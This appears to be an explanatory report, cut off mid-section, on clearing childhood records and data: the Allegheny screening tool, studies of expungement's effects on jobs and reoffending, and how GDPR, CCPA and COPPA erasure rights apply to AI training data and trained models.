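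The model has used information from the parents' own childhoods. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the variables in Version 2 of the model, including one for whether a parent was ever on juvenile probation. That variable has no time limit, so it still applies to a 40-year-old who was on probation at 15.

The designers began with 451 variables and used a method called LASSO to drop those that added little to the prediction. The parent's juvenile probation was among the 126 that remained. The county supplies the weights on request but did not print them in the report, so a reader can't tell from the report alone how much this variable matters, or even whether it raises or lowers the score.

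Critics object to the permanence of such variables. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of Version 2.1 by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, concluded that features families cannot change give them "no way to escape their pasts". Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who worked on the audit, add that juvenile probation data overrepresent Black children. They cite a study that found Black girls in the county were ten times more likely than white girls to end up in the juvenile justice system, and Black boys seven times more likely than white boys.

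The county replies that the tool has made decisions fairer, and cites research on the reports that the tool rated highest risk (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Staff had been investigating a larger share of these reports when the children were Black, and the tool cut the gap from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

Both sides may be right. The research compares decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, when staff could already look through county records by hand. It does not compare the tool with a version that ignores parents' childhood records. The tool could therefore improve on the old system and still disadvantage parents because of records from their adolescence.

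Allegheny County still uses its family screening tool, but it is unclear whether a parent's juvenile probation is still one of its inputs. The county has developed a Version 3 and, according to Fortune (2023), has updated the algorithm several times, sometimes removing data related to disabilities. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool in the present tense but does not list its current inputs.

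Expungement would only partly correct such a score. If a parent had the probation record expunged and the county deleted its own copy, the variable would be 0 the next time somebody reported the family, because Version 2 treats missing data as zero. But expungement would not undo any investigation that an earlier score had prompted. It would not change the model's weights either, because the designers calculated them from reports made between 2010 and 2014.

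An old record may sometimes help a person. The county also uses a risk model to decide which homeless people get priority for supportive housing, and that model draws on juvenile probation data too, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). A higher score helps the applicant, so if a juvenile record raises the score, expunging it could move them down the queue.

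### What researchers lose

Destroying records can also leave a state with misleading statistics. Rips gives the example of arrests of children in Illinois in 2014. A state agency published a total of 36,196 in 2016, before automatic clearing took effect. By 2019, the agency could supply data on only 13,133 of those arrests, nearly two-thirds fewer.

Arrests for drug charges and misdemeanors were more likely to be missing from the data, so felonies made up a larger share of the arrests that remained. Black children's share of arrests fell from 61% to 55%. A researcher who relied on the remaining data would have overestimated how serious young people's offences were and underestimated the racial disparity in arrests.

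Sealing can also distort research if researchers can't see the sealed records. In a New York study that Rips describes, researchers had special access to the sealed records of people arrested at 16 and 17. Those whose records remained open to researchers had higher reoffending rates than those whose records the state had sealed. A study of only the open records would have made the system look less successful than it was.

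Research exemptions are meant to prevent this. Rips counts eleven of the twenty states that destroy juvenile records as having some exemption that could help researchers. Four let agencies keep identifiable records, five let them keep data without names, and two have narrower provisions that might help indirectly. The count may be slightly off because it includes West Virginia, which Rips elsewhere lists as a state that doesn't expunge juvenile records. An exemption may also go unused. Illinois law allows agencies to keep de-identified data, but the 2014 arrests still disappeared.

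Rips suggests two ways to keep the statistics. A third party could hold the records with codes in place of names, or the police and courts could remove identifying details from the versions they keep. Neither is perfectly safe, because people can sometimes work out who a record describes even without a name. Rips mainly argues that a juvenile record contains information about both a child and what the government did, so the state can remove what identifies the child and still count its own arrests.

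### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

An AI company could use the same distinction to delete Robin's chat about self-harm but still count how many teenagers raised the subject that year.

Surviving copies are a problem for AI systems too. A background-check company's outdated file is much like a training set that somebody downloaded before the aunt took down her photographs. A warning flag based on Robin's chat could outlast the chat, just as an Allegheny score can outlast the record behind it. The hiring experiment also suggests that partial forgetting is risky. Suppose Illinois has expunged Robin's arrest and Robin lawfully denies it in a job application. If the employer's AI system then finds the arrest in an old chat or news article, the employer may think Robin lied.

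Information in a trained model is harder to seal than a court record. A court record has a case number, an index entry and a clerk responsible for it, so a judge can name it in an order, the clerk can find it, and somebody can check later that it has gone. A language model has no index entry for Robin and no clerk responsible for Robin's information. The company that built the model may control it as a whole, but if the company has released the weights publicly, it can't recall every copy.

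Even the Allegheny tool would be easier to correct than a chatbot, because its designers could remove the variable for a parent's juvenile probation and recalculate the weights of the others. A language model has no variable for Robin's arrest that could be removed in the same way.

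## Whether clearing a record improves later life

States clear people's records hoping they will then find better jobs and homes and stay out of trouble. For a long time hardly anyone could check whether this happened, partly because sealing a record usually hides it from researchers too. Economists have since linked court files to tax returns, and a team in Kansas has run a randomised trial. Nearly all of this evidence concerns adults with criminal records. There is less evidence on juvenile records, and it comes from a weaker method, but it is more encouraging.

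### People who ask for clearing

One of the most encouraging studies of adults, *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2019), compared people in Michigan who had obtained an expungement with similar people who had not. Within a year, recipients' wages were on average more than 22% above their earlier trend. Most of the gain came when unemployed people found jobs and people with very little work found steadier or better-paid work. Recipients' rates of later crime were also very low, and compared well even with the general population's.

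Few people got that far. Of those who were legally eligible, only 6.5% obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying.

This low uptake makes the wage result hard to interpret, because the 6.5% chose whether and when to apply. Suppose Robin finishes a training course at 24, decides to look for a proper job and petitions to clear the shoplifting arrest in preparation. Six months later Robin is working and earns more than before the expungement, but might have earned just as much without it. Comparing Robin with somebody who never applied doesn't solve the problem, since that person may not have been looking for work.

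Economists call this self-selection, and it is plausible in Michigan. Nearly seven in ten people seeking expungement there wanted to find a job or pursue a promotion, according to the Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Impacts of Expanding Petition Based Relief in Michigan*.

The low crime rates have the same weakness, because someone who completes the paperwork to clear an old conviction has probably already stopped committing crimes. The rates still partly address Funk's worry about public safety, because they show that the people whose records Michigan cleared were not especially dangerous, whatever the reason. That might not be true of the much wider group that automatic clearing would reach.

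### Clearing that nobody asked for

To avoid self-selection, researchers need to study people whose records changed without their asking. San Joaquin County, California, had thousands of them. In 2014, the state's voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some theft and drug possession felonies into misdemeanors and let people apply to have old convictions reduced too. The county's public defenders decided to file applications without waiting for people to contact them. They worked through lists of eligible people by the first letter of the surname, usually starting at A but sometimes switching to the end of the alphabet.

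Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, used federal tax data to test whether employment rose when a person's conviction was reduced. The timing of each reduction was close to random because it depended on surname, which has little to do with whether someone is about to find a job. Employment did not rise among the 4,967 people whose reductions the public defenders had started. The data make an increase of more than 3.6 percentage points in the year of the reduction unlikely.

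Another 655 people had probably phoned the office to ask for a reduction, since their applications went in before the clerks reached their letter. Their employment was 3.7 percentage points (12%) higher in the year of the reduction than in the year before, but it had started to rise before the reduction. They had also earned only $6,003 in the previous year, compared with $7,920 for the others. This is what one would expect if people apply after a bad spell and then recover. Someone who studied only these 655 people might have concluded that reducing a felony helps people find work.

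People can't take advantage of a better record if they don't know about it. Agan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the public defenders, who tried to tell a random half of about 9,000 people that their felonies had been reduced. Being in this group made no detectable difference to employment. This evidence is limited because the office could confirm reaching only about a quarter of that group, though others may have read the letter without replying.

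The California study also tested a fairly weak remedy. It reduced a felony to a misdemeanor, which stayed on the record, and only about 8% of the people were on a list of those with a single felony in the county. California also already stops background-check companies from reporting most convictions after seven years, with exceptions for health work and licensed occupations. Only 6% of the reductions that the public defenders started came within seven years of the conviction, so many employers could not have seen the felony even without the reduction.

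People with recent convictions did seem to benefit. For someone whose conviction was new, the estimated gain was 5.4 percentage points, or 16%, and the gain remained statistically significant for convictions up to four years old. The researchers call this suggestive because there were so few such cases.

The same economists then studied laws that remove a charge or conviction from background checks altogether. In *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024), they linked tax data to court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county. They first measured how employment changed after a charge. It fell by 10 to 20 percentage points after a first charge that led to a felony conviction. Six years after a first misdemeanor charge that did not lead to a conviction, employment was still about 6 points lower.

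Federal law provides a clean test of whether removing a record reverses its damage to employment. For jobs that pay less than $75,000 a year, the law bars background-check companies from reporting a charge that ended without a conviction after seven years. Maryland has a similar limit on reporting convictions for low-paid jobs. Employment did not jump at the seven-year mark for people with old charges, or for people in Maryland with old convictions. A jump would be expected if the visible record were what kept them out of work.

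Agan and colleagues studied earlier clearing in Pennsylvania. Between June 2019 and June 2020, the state automatically sealed millions of charges that had not led to a conviction, but at first it left out people who owed court fines or fees. The study compared these two groups among people aged 18 to 25, who are close to Robin's age in 2034, although their cases came from the adult courts. Sealing came five to six years after the charge on average, and sometimes after only 18 months. It had no detectable effect on employment, but the pandemic hit both groups at almost the same time and could have hidden a small benefit.

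The share of people earning money through gig platforms, such as ride-hailing apps, did rise after the seven-year mark, by about 0.4 percentage points from a base of 0.3%. The California study found a rise of the same size. These increases are small, but they are a clue to why clearing a record does so little elsewhere.

New Zealand automatically hides some convictions once a person has gone seven years without another. *Leaving the Past Behind* (Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum, 2025) found that this did not change whether people had a job, but that those in work earned 2% more per month. That is NZ$100 on a monthly salary of NZ$5,000 (AUT, *Are clean slates for criminals working?*).

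An earlier draft, *Is It Time to Let go of the Past?* (Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum, 2021), suggests that a clean record may have helped workers bargain over pay, although the data could not show this directly. The draft covers men aged 25 to 64, and the law excludes anyone who has been to prison. The study compares men who qualified with men whose convictions were more recent, so the result depends on the assumption that the two groups' earnings would otherwise have moved in parallel.

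### A randomised trial in Kansas

Judges can't grant expungements at random, so researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomized legal help instead, as they explain in *Study Exposes Complex Criminal Record Clearing Process* (2026), an episode of the lab's podcast, Proof Over Precedent. They worked with Kansas Legal Services, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes. From 2020 to 2022, they randomly assigned people who wanted an adult conviction cleared to receive either a lawyer for the whole case or an online self-help guide with a 30-minute consultation.

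Proof Over Precedent's *Will Clearing a Criminal Record Lead to Happiness (and Housing)?* (2026) describes a study of 348 people, about 178 of whom had lawyers. Within two years, 83% of the people with a lawyer had obtained an expungement, compared with 9% of the others. Because chance alone decided who got a lawyer, any later difference between the groups would most likely be due to the expungements.

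*The Final Stage Reentry Project* (2026) reports the results of the first randomised trial of expungement that its team knows of. The team submitted the report to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, in May 2026. People who obtained an expungement became more optimistic about finding better jobs and homes, but they didn't apply for more of them, and the team detected no improvement in employment, housing or life satisfaction. Reoffending did not change either, so the trial supports neither the hope that clearing a record reduces crime nor Funk's fear that it increases crime.

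Proof Over Precedent's *Expungement Expectations vs. Reality in Employment* (2026) reports that expungement was unlikely to have raised full-time employment by 2.3 percentage points or more, or new job applications by 2.4 points or more. These limits are surprisingly tight for a trial of 348 people. If half of each group had full-time jobs, the groups' employment rates in a single count could differ by ten points through chance. The limits therefore depend on repeated measurements of each person and on the team's statistical model. The range of plausible effects on wages was so wide that the trial can't establish whether expungement raised them.

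Even the increase in optimism was modest. The share of people who said their record put them off applying for a job fell by about five percentage points, and the team warned that this result might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes they tested.

The people in the trial may also have had less to gain than others with records. Most already had jobs, and most had stable homes. Marilyn Harp, a former head of Kansas Legal Services, pointed out that probation officers make people find work, and that people must then wait several more years before they can apply to clear their records.

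Nearly all participants (98%) wanted an expungement partly because the record no longer reflected who they were. The researchers found no sign that participants' life satisfaction improved, but they had to write their own questions because they could find no established ones. Harp said that clients very often describe a cloud lifting. A survey may miss that feeling, or it may fade as people get used to having a cleared record.

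The researchers disagreed about how a state should respond to this result. One of their data analysts argued that clearing records had done no visible harm, so the state should let people move on even if the benefit is only a short-lived good feeling. Jim Greiner, who directs the lab, said he found some of the opposing arguments persuasive, including the public's interest in seeing what the courts do.

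### Juvenile records

The results for adults may not apply to juvenile records, because a state can clear a juvenile record before the person has much of a career to damage. *Essays on the Economics of Juvenile Crime and Education* (Litwok, 2015) compared people who grew up in the fourteen states that expunged juvenile records automatically with people from states that required a petition.

This comparison works only if people in petition states rarely get their records expunged. Litwok wrote to officials in every state, and three petition states, Colorado, Michigan and Washington, sent usable figures. He divided the number of expungements each year by his estimate of new juvenile records and got rates between 0.2% and 10.7%. Maine had no statistics, but leading juvenile prosecutors there recalled fewer than 50 requests in twenty years. Whether someone's juvenile record was expunged therefore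 depended largely on whether they grew up in an automatic state. The comparison also avoids the Michigan study's self-selection problem, because nobody in an automatic state had to apply.

Litwok used data from a US government survey of 8,984 people aged 12 to 16 at the end of 1996. They regularly answered questions about arrests, convictions, education and income. In the part of the sample he could use, 403 people reported a juvenile conviction.

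Among these 403 people, those from states with automatic expungement were 14.3 percentage points less likely to be arrested after age 20. In the whole sample, people with a juvenile conviction were about 25 points more likely to be arrested after 20 than people with no juvenile arrest, so automatic expungement appears to remove more than half of that gap. People from automatic states were also 7.7 points more likely to attend college and 5.1 points more likely to graduate, and their income in their mid-to-late twenties was about 25% higher. But with so few people, the differences in education and income could easily be due to chance.

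States that expunge records automatically might also be more lenient with teenagers in other ways. Litwok tried to adjust for this with measures such as how many juveniles a state locks up relative to its crime rate. He also compared convicted teenagers with other teenagers in the same state, and tested whether the gap between them was smaller in states with automatic expungement. This cancels out anything about a state that affects both groups equally.

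The second method produced similar results. Convicted teenagers in automatic states were 12 to 15 percentage points more likely to avoid later arrest, and their income was 22% to 28% higher. The income difference was statistically significant this time, but the college difference still wasn't.

In another check, teenagers who had been arrested but not convicted did no better in states with automatic expungement than in other states. They had no conviction to expunge, so the policy should have done little for them. But if those states simply treated young people in trouble better, these teenagers should have done better there too.

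Litwok also tested whether clearing records encourages teenagers to offend. His economic model predicted that more teenagers would commit a first offence if they knew the state would wipe their records, because offending would be less risky. He found no significant difference in juvenile arrests between the two kinds of state. He thinks the most likely reason is that teenagers don't know the law. Under the model, the drop in later offending occurs because adults with clean records have better prospects to lose.

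The study's main weakness is that it could not compare the same state before and after a change in the law. Only Vermont had switched from petitions to automatic expungement in the preceding thirty years, and Litwok had no data from around the time of the switch. He concedes that states with automatic expungement might have had better community programmes for young offenders. The check on teenagers without a conviction would not detect the effect of such programmes if they served only convicted teenagers.

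The numbers are also small. If the 403 were spread across the country like the rest of the sample, only about 80 lived in automatic states. The survey had no question about whether anyone's record had been expunged, and some serious offences would not have qualified. These people turned 18 around 2000, when an old case was harder to find online than it is now.

Litwok's study is still the best evidence here that clearing records can help people who got into trouble as children. It fits the labelling theorists' prediction better than Funk's does. But Prescott and Starr also found a large gain, and other researchers found nothing similar when they studied adults whose records were changed without their asking. Litwok's result could shrink in the same way if a state changed its law and researchers measured the effect.

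### Why clearing a record may change so little

Most of the adults in these studies waited years for their records to be cleared.

| Study | Whose records | When the record was cleared or reduced | Effect on jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agan and colleagues, California | Adults | Usually more than seven years after conviction | None on average; a possible gain when under four years |
| Agan and colleagues, seven-year limits | Adults | Seven years after the charge or conviction | None on average, except in gig work |
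| Agan and colleagues, Pennsylvania | Adults aged 18 to 25 | Five to six years after the charge on average | None detected |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, New Zealand | Adults | Seven years after the last sentence | No more jobs; 2% higher pay |
| Kansas trial | Adults | At least three or five years after completing the sentence, for most offences | No more jobs; pay unclear |
| Litwok | Juveniles | Varied by state | Higher income by one of two methods |

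By then, many employers may no longer care. Agan and colleagues asked 505 people with hiring experience about a well-qualified candidate who turned out to have been charged with a crime. If the charge was for misdemeanor theft in the previous year and had not led to a conviction, 62% would not hire the candidate. If a drug or theft charge without a conviction was seven years old, only 15% to 25% would refuse. This is reasonable, because people in the Texas data who had gone six years without a new charge or conviction were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the public.

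Employers losing interest in old records can't be the whole explanation. If it were, people's employment should recover as their records age, but it stays low for years after a first charge. Agan and colleagues think that a record does harm early, by leaving gaps in a person's work history that remain after the record is cleared. Someone who loses a job over a charge and spends two years out of work will still have a two-year gap to explain after the court seals the case. Gig work fits this account well, because the platforms check criminal records but mostly don't ask about previous jobs.

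Studies of medical debt show a similar pattern. Agan and colleagues cite a trial in which paying off people's medical debts more than a year after they arose did not improve their finances or mental health. In another experiment, patients who got financial relief just before leaving hospital later used more healthcare, and doctors detected more cases of diabetes and depression among them.

If delay is the problem, a null result could be a reason to clear records sooner rather than stop clearing them. The Kansas team leans towards this explanation but says it has no direct evidence favouring it over others. But in Pennsylvania, sealing a charge after only 18 months did not noticeably help either. None of these studies tested sealing a record immediately.

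Surviving copies could also weaken the effect of clearing. The Kansas researchers found some convictions still public after a court had ordered agencies to hide them, and some records of prison stays with no conviction attached. However, copies probably can't explain the results on the seven-year limits. Agan and colleagues examined more than 11 million charges reported by one large background-check company, and none of the charges without a conviction were over seven years old. To get around the law, most employers would have had to search for older charges themselves, which would be expensive for a firm that hires many people.

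### Employers who guess

Employers who can't see whether an applicant has a criminal record may also guess. Economists have studied this mainly through "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records at the start of hiring.

Suppose an employer gains 10 points of value from hiring somebody without a record and loses 20 points from hiring somebody with one. A hundred people apply from Northside, 40 of them with records, and a hundred from Southside, 10 of them with records. When the employer can see the records, it considers the 60 people from Northside and the 90 from Southside who have none. When a law hides the records, the employer can only work out what an average applicant from each neighbourhood is worth:

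Northside: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Southside: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

It now considers everybody from Southside and nobody from Northside. The 40 Northsiders with records have gained nothing, and the 60 without records are no longer considered. Only the 10 Southsiders with records are better off. Funk's worry about first-time offenders follows the same logic.

Real employers are less extreme, and the characteristic researchers worry about most is race. Dasgupta and colleagues review the main studies. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 made-up job applications to employers in New York and New Jersey before and after such laws took effect. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call applicants who had none, but Agan and Starr also found that removing the question may encourage racial discrimination. Doleac and Hansen concluded that the laws reduced employment among young,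 low-skilled Black men by 5.1%.

Other results are less worrying. Craigie found that the laws raised public-sector employment among people with convictions by about 30%. Rose found that a law in Seattle made almost no difference to people with records, and suspected that employers had moved their checks later in the hiring process. Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same problem in New Zealand, where the law hides old convictions at every stage of hiring, and found no significant differences between ethnic groups. One possible reason is that the law covers only people who have gone seven years without a conviction, so employers have less to worry about.

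It is unlikely that clearing records does so little for adults mainly because employers use race to guess who has a record. If that were the main reason, white people should still have gained when their records disappeared from background checks. Agan and colleagues found no rise in employment in any racial group when charges without a conviction reached the seven-year limit.

### What carries over to AI

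None of these studies measured what happens to people when an AI system forgets something about them. They tested official records, which employers routinely look up. A court record can start to do harm as soon as a charge becomes public, but Robin can't lose a job over a chat about self-harm unless an employer sees it or a system uses it. If the chat has stayed private, it hasn't damaged Robin's work history, so it isn't too late for deletion to prevent that harm. The disappointing results for adults are therefore weak evidence against deleting a chat that nobody else has seen. They are better evidence about information that has already spread, such as a news story that chatbots have been repeating for years.

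The timing of deletion also differs between people who are minors now and adults whose childhood data is already old. If a company deleted Robin's chats on Robin's eighteenth birthday in 2028, Robin would not yet have much of a work history. That resembles the early clearing for which Litwok and the California study found some promising signs. A 35-year-old whose teenage posts have been public for two decades is more like the adults who waited years to clear their records. Deletion might still matter to that person for privacy or consent, but nobody should promise that it will lead to a better job.

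AI could also weaken one of the protections that official clearing relies on. Agan and colleagues thought the cost would keep many employers from searching widely for old records. An AI system that can search news archives and old web pages in seconds would make this much cheaper. It could also guess what it can't find from what it has learned about people of Robin's age, school or neighbourhood. Guessing is a smaller danger for private chats than it was for criminal records under "ban the box" laws. Employers were used to asking about criminal records and wanted a substitute when they no longer could, but they have never routinely seen applicants' conversations with chatbots.

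The evidence on uptake probably applies best to AI systems. Few eligible people in Michigan obtained an expungement, and among people in Kansas who had asked for help, few obtained one quickly without a lawyer. A delete button is far easier than a court petition, so these low rates don't predict how many people would ask a company to erase their childhood data. But the Kansas forms included questions about details such as the arresting officer's badge number, which hardly anyone could remember years later. A company that asked Robin to list the date of each chat, or every product that might hold a copy, would create the same kind of obstacle.

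## What the right to erasure says about childhood data

In the European Union and the UK, an adult can ask a company to erase data it collected from them as a child. In the United States, this right depends on the state, the person's age and who supplied the data. The European rules are closest to restricting use and letting the person choose, because companies usually don't have to erase data until somebody asks. None of the laws described here requires companies to erase childhood data when the person turns 18.

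### Article 17 and its childhood clause

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has kept its own version since Brexit. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report by the board of Europe's national privacy regulators, lists six grounds on which people can use the right to erasure in Article 17. A company must erase data if it no longer needs the data, if the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing it, or if the person successfully objects to the processing. It must also erase data that it processed unlawfully, data that another law requires it to delete, and some data that online services collected from children.

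The childhood clause, Article 17(1)(f), refers to Article 8, which sets the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data. That age is 16 unless a country chooses a lower one, down to 13. People of any age can withdraw consent, but a company may then keep the data if it has another legal basis. The childhood clause contains no such condition.

The GDPR also has recitals, introductory passages that guide how courts read the articles. Recital 38 says children need specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks. Recital 65 says people should be able to use the right "notwithstanding the fact that he or she is no longer a child". When someone asks a company to erase data they provided as a child, the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, advises the company to agree whenever it can. Parliament amended UK data law in 2025 but left the right to erasure in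 place.

The childhood clause depends on consent, which leaves a gap because companies often train AI on the basis of "legitimate interests", as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. That basis lets a company use data without asking, unless the person's interests outweigh the company's. Robin would then have to object to the training, and the company could refuse if it had compelling reasons.

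Childhood still counts when a regulator weighs those interests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) quotes a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's highest court doubted that improving a product could justify such extensive processing, particularly if the user was a child. Article 51 of France's data protection act goes further, requiring a company to erase, on request, data that an online service collected while the person was a minor, whether or not the company relied on consent.

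Robin also has an argument that would work at any age. A chat about self-harm contains health data, which companies may not process without a special justification, such as explicit consent. If the company has none, the processing is unlawful and Robin can demand erasure.

Companies can refuse a valid request on five grounds: free expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. A chatbot company might keep Robin's chat because it expects a lawsuit over how the chatbot responded. The ICO thinks the right to erasure is more likely to outweigh free expression if the person supplied the data as a child without understanding the consequences.

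The GDPR also has something close to sealing. Under Article 18, a person can ask a company to keep data but stop using them, for example because the person needs them for a legal claim. A victim of online grooming could use this to preserve evidence. But Article 18 applies only in a few situations, so it isn't a general right to have childhood data sealed.

### Who may ask

The right belongs to the person the data describe, and a parent can use it on behalf of a young child. The ICO advises that if a child understands enough to exercise their own rights, companies should consider the child's wishes before acting on a parent's request. Adults can request erasure without involving their parents, even if a parent gave the original consent. Robin could therefore ask alone at 24, and probably could have at 15.

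Parents and children may disagree about deleting data. Suppose Robin, at 15, had wanted to delete the chat about self-harm without telling anyone, while a parent wanted to keep it to show a doctor. The ICO has no fixed rule for this. A company should consider how well the child understands the situation and what is in the child's best interests. If two parents disagree, the child's best interests should prevail. This is hard for a chatbot company to judge, because it may know nothing about the family beyond what the child typed.

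Adults have sought erasure on the grounds that they were minors at the time of posting, and regulators can accept that argument. According to the EDPB, Finland's regulator found that a person had the right to have their data removed from an internet forum because they were underage when the messages were posted.

Photographs that a parent or an aunt posted are a harder case. The childhood clause doesn't fit them well, because the platform collected them from an adult. The GDPR also exempts purely personal and household activities, so it doesn't cover an aunt who keeps an album for the family. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2003 that the exemption doesn't cover publishing information online for anyone to see. In 2020, a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to take down pictures of her grandchildren that she had posted on social media without their mother's permission. She faced a penalty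 of €50 for each day she didn't comply, up to €1,000.

Some newer laws address family posts directly. A 2024 French law makes parents jointly responsible for protecting their child's image, and lets a judge stop one parent from publishing pictures without the other's agreement. In 2025, after the parenting vlogger Ruby Franke was convicted of abusing her children, Utah gave adults a way to remove online content that featured them as children. The law is aimed at families who earn money from their videos, so it would probably not help Robin with an aunt's holiday photographs.

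### Narrower rights in the United States

California's "eraser" law, which took effect in 2015, lets registered users under 18 remove posts they made on a website or app. The right ends at 18, so a 24-year-old can't use it to remove something they posted as a minor. The law doesn't cover copies that other people posted, and a company can comply by hiding the post from other users while keeping it on its servers. It doesn't apply to private chats at all, because nobody else could see them.

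The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is more useful to adults. It lets Californians of any age ask a business to delete personal information that it collected *from* them, with exceptions for security, free speech, some research and certain internal uses. This would cover Robin's chat, but not photographs that the aunt uploaded. The business must also tell its contractors to delete the information. It must notify any companies it sold or shared the information with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

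California's Delete Act partly fills the gap for information that came from somebody else. It applies to data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The Act created a single website where residents can ask every registered broker to delete their information, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. It therefore covers some companies Robin has never heard of, but not the chatbot company Robin used.

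About twenty states now have general privacy laws, most of which include a right to deletion, but their wording differs in ways that matter for childhood data. Virginia's right covers data "provided by or obtained about" a person, while Utah's covers only data the person provided. Even in Virginia, a company that got the data from another source can choose to stop using them for most purposes instead of deleting them.

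The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects only children under 13. A service aimed at young children, or one that knows a user is under 13, needs a parent's consent to collect the child's personal information. The parent can later have that information deleted, but COPPA does not give the child a matching right in adulthood.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies must now publish a written retention policy, and may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for, never indefinitely. This limit is the part of American law that most resembles default erasure, because it applies even if the family never asks for deletion.

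The amendments also require separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that sharing the information to train AI is not integral. A parent can therefore let a child use a homework app without letting the app's owner sell the child's questions to an AI developer. This consent covers disclosure to others, so it gives less protection when the company that runs the app also trains the model.

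Earlier enforcement shows why deletion has to cover more than the original file. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a COPPA case over its Alexa voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that it kept written transcripts even when parents asked it to delete the recordings.

| Law | Who can ask | Robin's chat, at 24 | The aunt's public photographs |
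|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | The person at any age, or a parent for a young child | Covered, with exceptions | Covered, but not by the childhood clause |
| California's eraser law | Registered users under 18 | Not covered | Not covered |
| CCPA | Californians of any age | Covered, with exceptions | Not covered, because Robin didn't supply them |
| COPPA | Parents of children under 13 | Not covered | Not covered |

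### When a trained model counts as personal data

A request to erase data from a model has a legal basis in Europe only if the model contains personal data. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether models trained on personal data ever contain it. The board answered in Opinion 28/2024 that such models are not always anonymous, and that regulators should examine each one.

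If a company builds a model to imitate one person's voice, or to answer questions about specific people in its training data, the model clearly contains personal data. The EDPB considers other models anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining them by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider every method that the company or anyone else, including people who aren't supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use.

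Most large chatbots would struggle to meet this standard, because researchers have often extracted training data from language models. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, concludes that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, had argued in July 2024 that storing a language model doesn't amount to storing personal data, although a company must still respect people's rights over its chatbot's inputs and outputs.

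If a company can prove that a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, even if the company trained it unlawfully. Regulators could still punish the company for the training. If the model is not anonymous, people's rights over their data extend to the model. The EDPB notes that a regulator may then order a company to erase part of a training set or, if that isn't possible and the order is proportionate, the whole set or the model. American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models.

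The anonymity test covers everyone in the training data, which partly helps Robin. If researchers extracted a stranger's phone number from the model, that would be evidence that the model is not anonymous and that the GDPR applies to it, but it wouldn't show that the model had memorised anything about Robin.

California has adopted a similar idea in much less detail. Since 2025, personal information under the CCPA can include information held in AI systems that can output it. This makes it harder for a company to argue that a model can never contain personal information, but the law has no instructions for deleting one person's information from a model.

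### Which company has to act

Several companies may be responsible for the same childhood data. Suppose the chatbot that Robin used in 2025 was part of a small homework app. The app's owner passed users' chats to an AI developer, which trained a model on them. A recruitment firm then built the model into software that screens job applicants.

Robin can write to any of the three companies without first proving that it has the data. Under the GDPR, each company that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and must answer for its own use. The app's owner has to deal with the stored chat, the developer with its training set and model, and the recruitment firm with the copy of the model it runs.

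Companies also have to pass the message on. If the app's owner erases the chat, Article 19 requires it to tell the developer, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The developer's duties depend on how it distributes the model, as Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, explain:

- If the developer runs the model on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, it has to update only its own copy.
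- If it gives the model to known customers, such as the recruitment firm, it must make a proportionate effort to tell them about the erasure. The French regulator also expects it to supply an updated model and, if necessary, require customers by contract to use it.
- If it publishes the model for anyone to download, Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform the other controllers, taking account of cost and technology. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, so telling all of them is close to impossible.

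The recruitment firm can't simply blame the developer, because the EDPB expects a company that deploys another company's model to check whether it was trained lawfully. This could include finding out where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. But the firm probably has no access to the training data, so it may be able to do little more than filter the model's answers or wait for an update.

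When other people build models from an earlier one, the new models are hard to trace, so Grasshoff and colleagues call them "models in the dark". If a fourth company had adapted the developer's model before Robin complained, its version could still contain what the original had memorised. Updating the original wouldn't fix the adapted version, and Robin would have no way of knowing it existed. The researchers suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like that of ordinary software, though they doubt everyone would use it.

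### Robin's request, step by step

Suppose Robin lives in France and today's rules still apply in 2034. Robin first writes to the company that owns the homework app, using the email address on the old account. The company can ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who Robin is. It must reply within a month, or tell Robin within that month that it needs up to two more.

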